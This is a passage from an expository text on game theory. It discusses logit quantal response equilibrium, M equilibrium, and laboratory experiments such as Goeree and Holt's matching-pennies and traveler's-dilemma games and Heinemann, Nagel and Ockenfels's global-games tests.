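The parameter $\lambda$ measures the precision of players' choices. At $\lambda = 0$, players choose all actions equally often. At $\lambda = 10$, they choose an action that pays 0.1 more than another about 2.7 times as often. As $\lambda$ grows without bound, any limit of these equilibria is a Nash equilibrium.

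For the thief and the guard, let $p$ be the probability that the thief robs the vault and $q$ the probability that the guard watches it. The logit conditions are

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \lambda\,\bigl(1 - (1+d)q\bigr), \qquad \ln\frac{q}{1-q} = \lambda\,(2p - 1).$$

If $d > -1$, $p$ falls as $q$ rises in the first equation and $q$ rises with $p$ in the second, so the equations have exactly one solution, which varies smoothly with $d$. Solving them numerically gives these values of $p$.

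| $d$ | $\lambda = 10$ | $\lambda = 100$ | $\lambda = 1000$ | Nash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.01 | 0.646 | 0.731 | 1.000 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.640 | 0.533 | 0.505 | anything from 1/2 to 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.634 | 0.523 | 0.502 | 1/2 |

At $\lambda = 10$, the guard's expected payoff falls only from 0.63 to 0.62 as $d$ rises from −0.01 to 0.01. At $\lambda = 1000$, the thief's behaviour changes almost as abruptly as in the Nash equilibrium.

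At $d = 0$, $p$ tends to 1/2 as $\lambda$ grows, although Selten's test for mistakes selects $p = 1$. A precise guard goes to the shed so rarely that the vault's advantage is too small for a slightly noisy thief to notice. The prediction therefore depends on the kind of mistakes as well as their frequency.

### What smoothing costs

The analyst has to choose or estimate $\lambda$. Bland and Turocy (2024) point out in *Quantal response equilibrium as a structural model for estimation* that $\lambda$ is measured in units of inverse utility, so its value depends on the unit of payoff. If we restate payoffs in cents instead of dollars, we have to divide $\lambda$ by 100 to keep the same predictions.

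The logit formula is an assumption. *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, 2007) proves that without further assumptions about the errors, quantal response equilibrium can fit any behaviour in any finite game. A good fit is informative only if the analyst restricts the errors in advance, for instance by using the same $\lambda$ in several games.

Smoothing can also fail to remove jumps. In the coordination game with bonus $t$ for playing B, let $q$ be each player's probability of choosing B. The logit condition is

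$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q} = \lambda\,(2q - 1 + t).$$

When $\lambda$ is at most 2, there is one solution for every $t$, and it changes continuously with $t$. At $\lambda = 5$, there are three solutions whenever $t$ lies between about −0.36 and 0.36. If the players start at the solution with the smallest $q$ and $t$ rises past 0.36, that solution disappears and $q$ jumps from 0.11 to 0.999.

Analysts often choose among several solutions by following the principal branch, the curve that starts with every action equally likely at $\lambda = 0$. In the coordination game, this rule gives B a low probability when $t$ is negative and a high one when $t$ is positive, so at $\lambda = 5$, $q$ jumps from 0.007 to 0.993 as $t$ rises through zero. A game with a unique Nash equilibrium can still have several logit solutions, and *On the smooth unfolding of bifurcations in quantal-response equilibria* (2023)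 finds them in versions of the prisoner's dilemma.

One shortcut avoids multiple solutions by computing each action's payoff from how often the other players actually chose each of their actions. But Bland and Turocy show that this turns the game into separate decision problems and can misrepresent how well the equilibrium model fits, especially in games where players randomise. The shortcut also can't predict play in a changed game, because it needs frequencies that nobody has observed yet.

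Jacob Goeree and Philippos Louis proposed M equilibrium, which has no noise parameter. It consists of a set of possible choices and a set of possible beliefs. Players choose an action more often if they believe it pays more. Their beliefs about others may be wrong, as long as the actions' expected payoffs rank in the same order under those beliefs as under the others' true behaviour. Any point inside the set of choices still satisfies these conditions after a small enough payoff change. For the thief and the guard at $d = -0.01$, the set contains every $p$ and $q$ from 1/2 to 1. At $d = 0.01$, the only difference is that $q$ can't exceed 0.99. The prediction is stable, but it implies little more than that both players favour the vault.

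### Behaviour that moves when the Nash equilibrium doesn't

People often respond to payoff changes that leave the Nash prediction unchanged. In *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions*, Goeree and Holt (2001) randomly paired students to play several games for money, each game only once. In one version of matching pennies, the row player got 80 cents and the column player got 40 at (Top, Left) and (Bottom, Right), and these payoffs were swapped at the other two outcomes. Goeree and Holt then changed only the row player's payoff at (Top, Left).

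| Row player's payoff at (Top, Left) | Top: Nash | Top: observed | Left: Nash | Left: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44 | 50% | 8% | 91% | 80% |
| 80 | 50% | 48% | 50% | 48% |
| 320 | 50% | 96% | 12.5% | 16% |

The Nash equilibrium keeps the row player at 50% because the column player's payoffs don't change. The column players did roughly what the theory predicts, but the row players responded to their own payoffs. Practice doesn't remove this effect, which persisted for as many as 50 rounds in similar games that Goeree and Holt cite.

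Logit equilibrium correctly predicts the direction of the effect but not its size. If both players have the same $\lambda$ and care only about their expected earnings, the predicted probability of Top in the 320-cent version never exceeds about 85%.

The Nash equilibrium varies smoothly with the payoff that the experimenters changed, so this result concerns the accuracy of Nash equilibrium, not its discontinuity. But the thief's jump to robbing the shed half the time comes from the same indifference condition. If thieves behaved like these row players, they would rob the shed more often as its value rose, instead of switching suddenly.

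In the traveler's dilemma, two players each claim a whole number of cents from 180 to 300. Both receive the lower claim, but the player who claimed less also gets a reward $R$, and the other pays a penalty $R$. If $R$ is more than 1, it is always worth undercutting the other player by a cent, so 180 is the only rationalizable claim, and the only Nash equilibrium is for both players to claim it.

Fifty students played this game with a penalty of $R = 180$ and with $R = 5$. At $R = 180$, almost 80% claimed 180, and the average claim was 201. At $R = 5$, roughly the same share claimed 300, and the average claim was 280. When other students played a similar game repeatedly with a penalty of 5, claims rose over time.

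The equilibrium at 180 is strict for both penalties, so again no equilibrium disappears. But if both players claim 300, a player can gain at most 4 cents by changing their claim when $R = 5$, compared with 179 cents when $R = 180$. When $R = 5$, the pair of claims at 300 is therefore an approximate equilibrium with a small tolerance, even though it is as far as possible from the exact one.

In another of the experiments, each player chose an effort from 110 to 170 and got the lower of the two efforts minus $c$ times their own effort. Any pair of equal efforts is a strict equilibrium if $c$ is between 0 and 1. Yet most players chose efforts at or near 170 when $c = 0.1$ and at or near 110 when $c = 0.9$. The equilibria all survived the payoff change, but the players moved from one end of the set to the other, so continuity of the equilibrium correspondence is not enough to make behaviour stable.

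In another experiment, the first player could take a safe payoff or let the second player choose between an outcome that was better for both and one that was worse for both. When the worse outcome was clearly costly for the second player, most first players let them choose, and no second player chose the worse outcome. When it cost the second player only 2 cents, most first players took the safe payoff, and only about a third of pairs reached the better outcome. If the second player always chooses the better option, the predicted outcome is the same in both cases. But when the second player's payoffs were nearly tied, first players seem to have allowed for the possibility that the second player would choose the worse outcome.

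### Testing a jump caused by information

The theory of global games predicts that small private errors about the payoffs can reduce several equilibria to one, a discontinuity that experimenters can test more directly. In *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture*, Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2002) compared public information with private signals in 25 sessions of 15 participants each, in Frankfurt and Barcelona.

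Participants chose between a safe payoff $T$ of 20 or 50 and a risky option that paid $Y$ if enough of the group chose it and nothing otherwise. A computer drew $Y$ at random between 10 and 90, and the risky option needed fewer people to succeed when $Y$ was higher. In most sessions, it succeeded at $Y = 40$ if at least 10 people chose it. Everyone saw $Y$ in 13 sessions, while in the other 12 each person saw a private signal within 10 of it.

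In theory, with public information and the usual requirement, everyone choosing the safe option and everyone choosing the risky one are both equilibria for any $Y$ from $T$ to 76. With private signals there is only one equilibrium, in which players choose the risky option when their signal exceeds a threshold. In practice, about 92% of inexperienced participants' strategies were sensible threshold strategies in both kinds of session. The table shows the average value of $Y$ above which the risky option succeeded.

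| Safe payoff | Predicted threshold, private signals | Observed, private signals | Observed, public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 41.8 | 44.2 | 40.5 |
| 50 | 66.0 | 54.7 | 52.8 |

Public information lowered the threshold by about 2.5 on average, after controlling for other differences between sessions. It didn't make the outcome harder to predict. Heinemann and colleagues conjecture that behaviour changes continuously as private errors shrink to zero, although the set of equilibria doesn't.

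The private signals in the experiment had sizeable errors, so it didn't directly test what happens as errors vanish. But the theory predicts almost the same thresholds for vanishing errors, 44 and 64, so most of the predicted change comes when the errors disappear completely. The results are consistent with Nash equilibrium with public information, because the observed thresholds are among the many it allows, but they suggest that the additional equilibria had little effect on what people did.

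The thresholds moved in the predicted direction when the safe payoff changed, but the theory predicted their level much less accurately when the safe payoff was 50. In the published version, *The Theory of Global Games on Test* (2004), Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels report that thresholds with public information deviate from the global-game prediction towards the equilibrium with the highest payoffs. A simpler model, in which each player expects every other player to take the risk independently with probability 2/3, fits those sessions better and gives best thresholds of 40 and 52. However, Heinemann and colleagues chose 2/3 after seeing the data.

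In a 2009 follow-up, Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels measured how uncertain people were about each other's choices by finding the sure payment they would accept instead of playing a coordination game. The group's overall behaviour was again fairly predictable, but neither the pure nor the mixed Nash equilibria described it.
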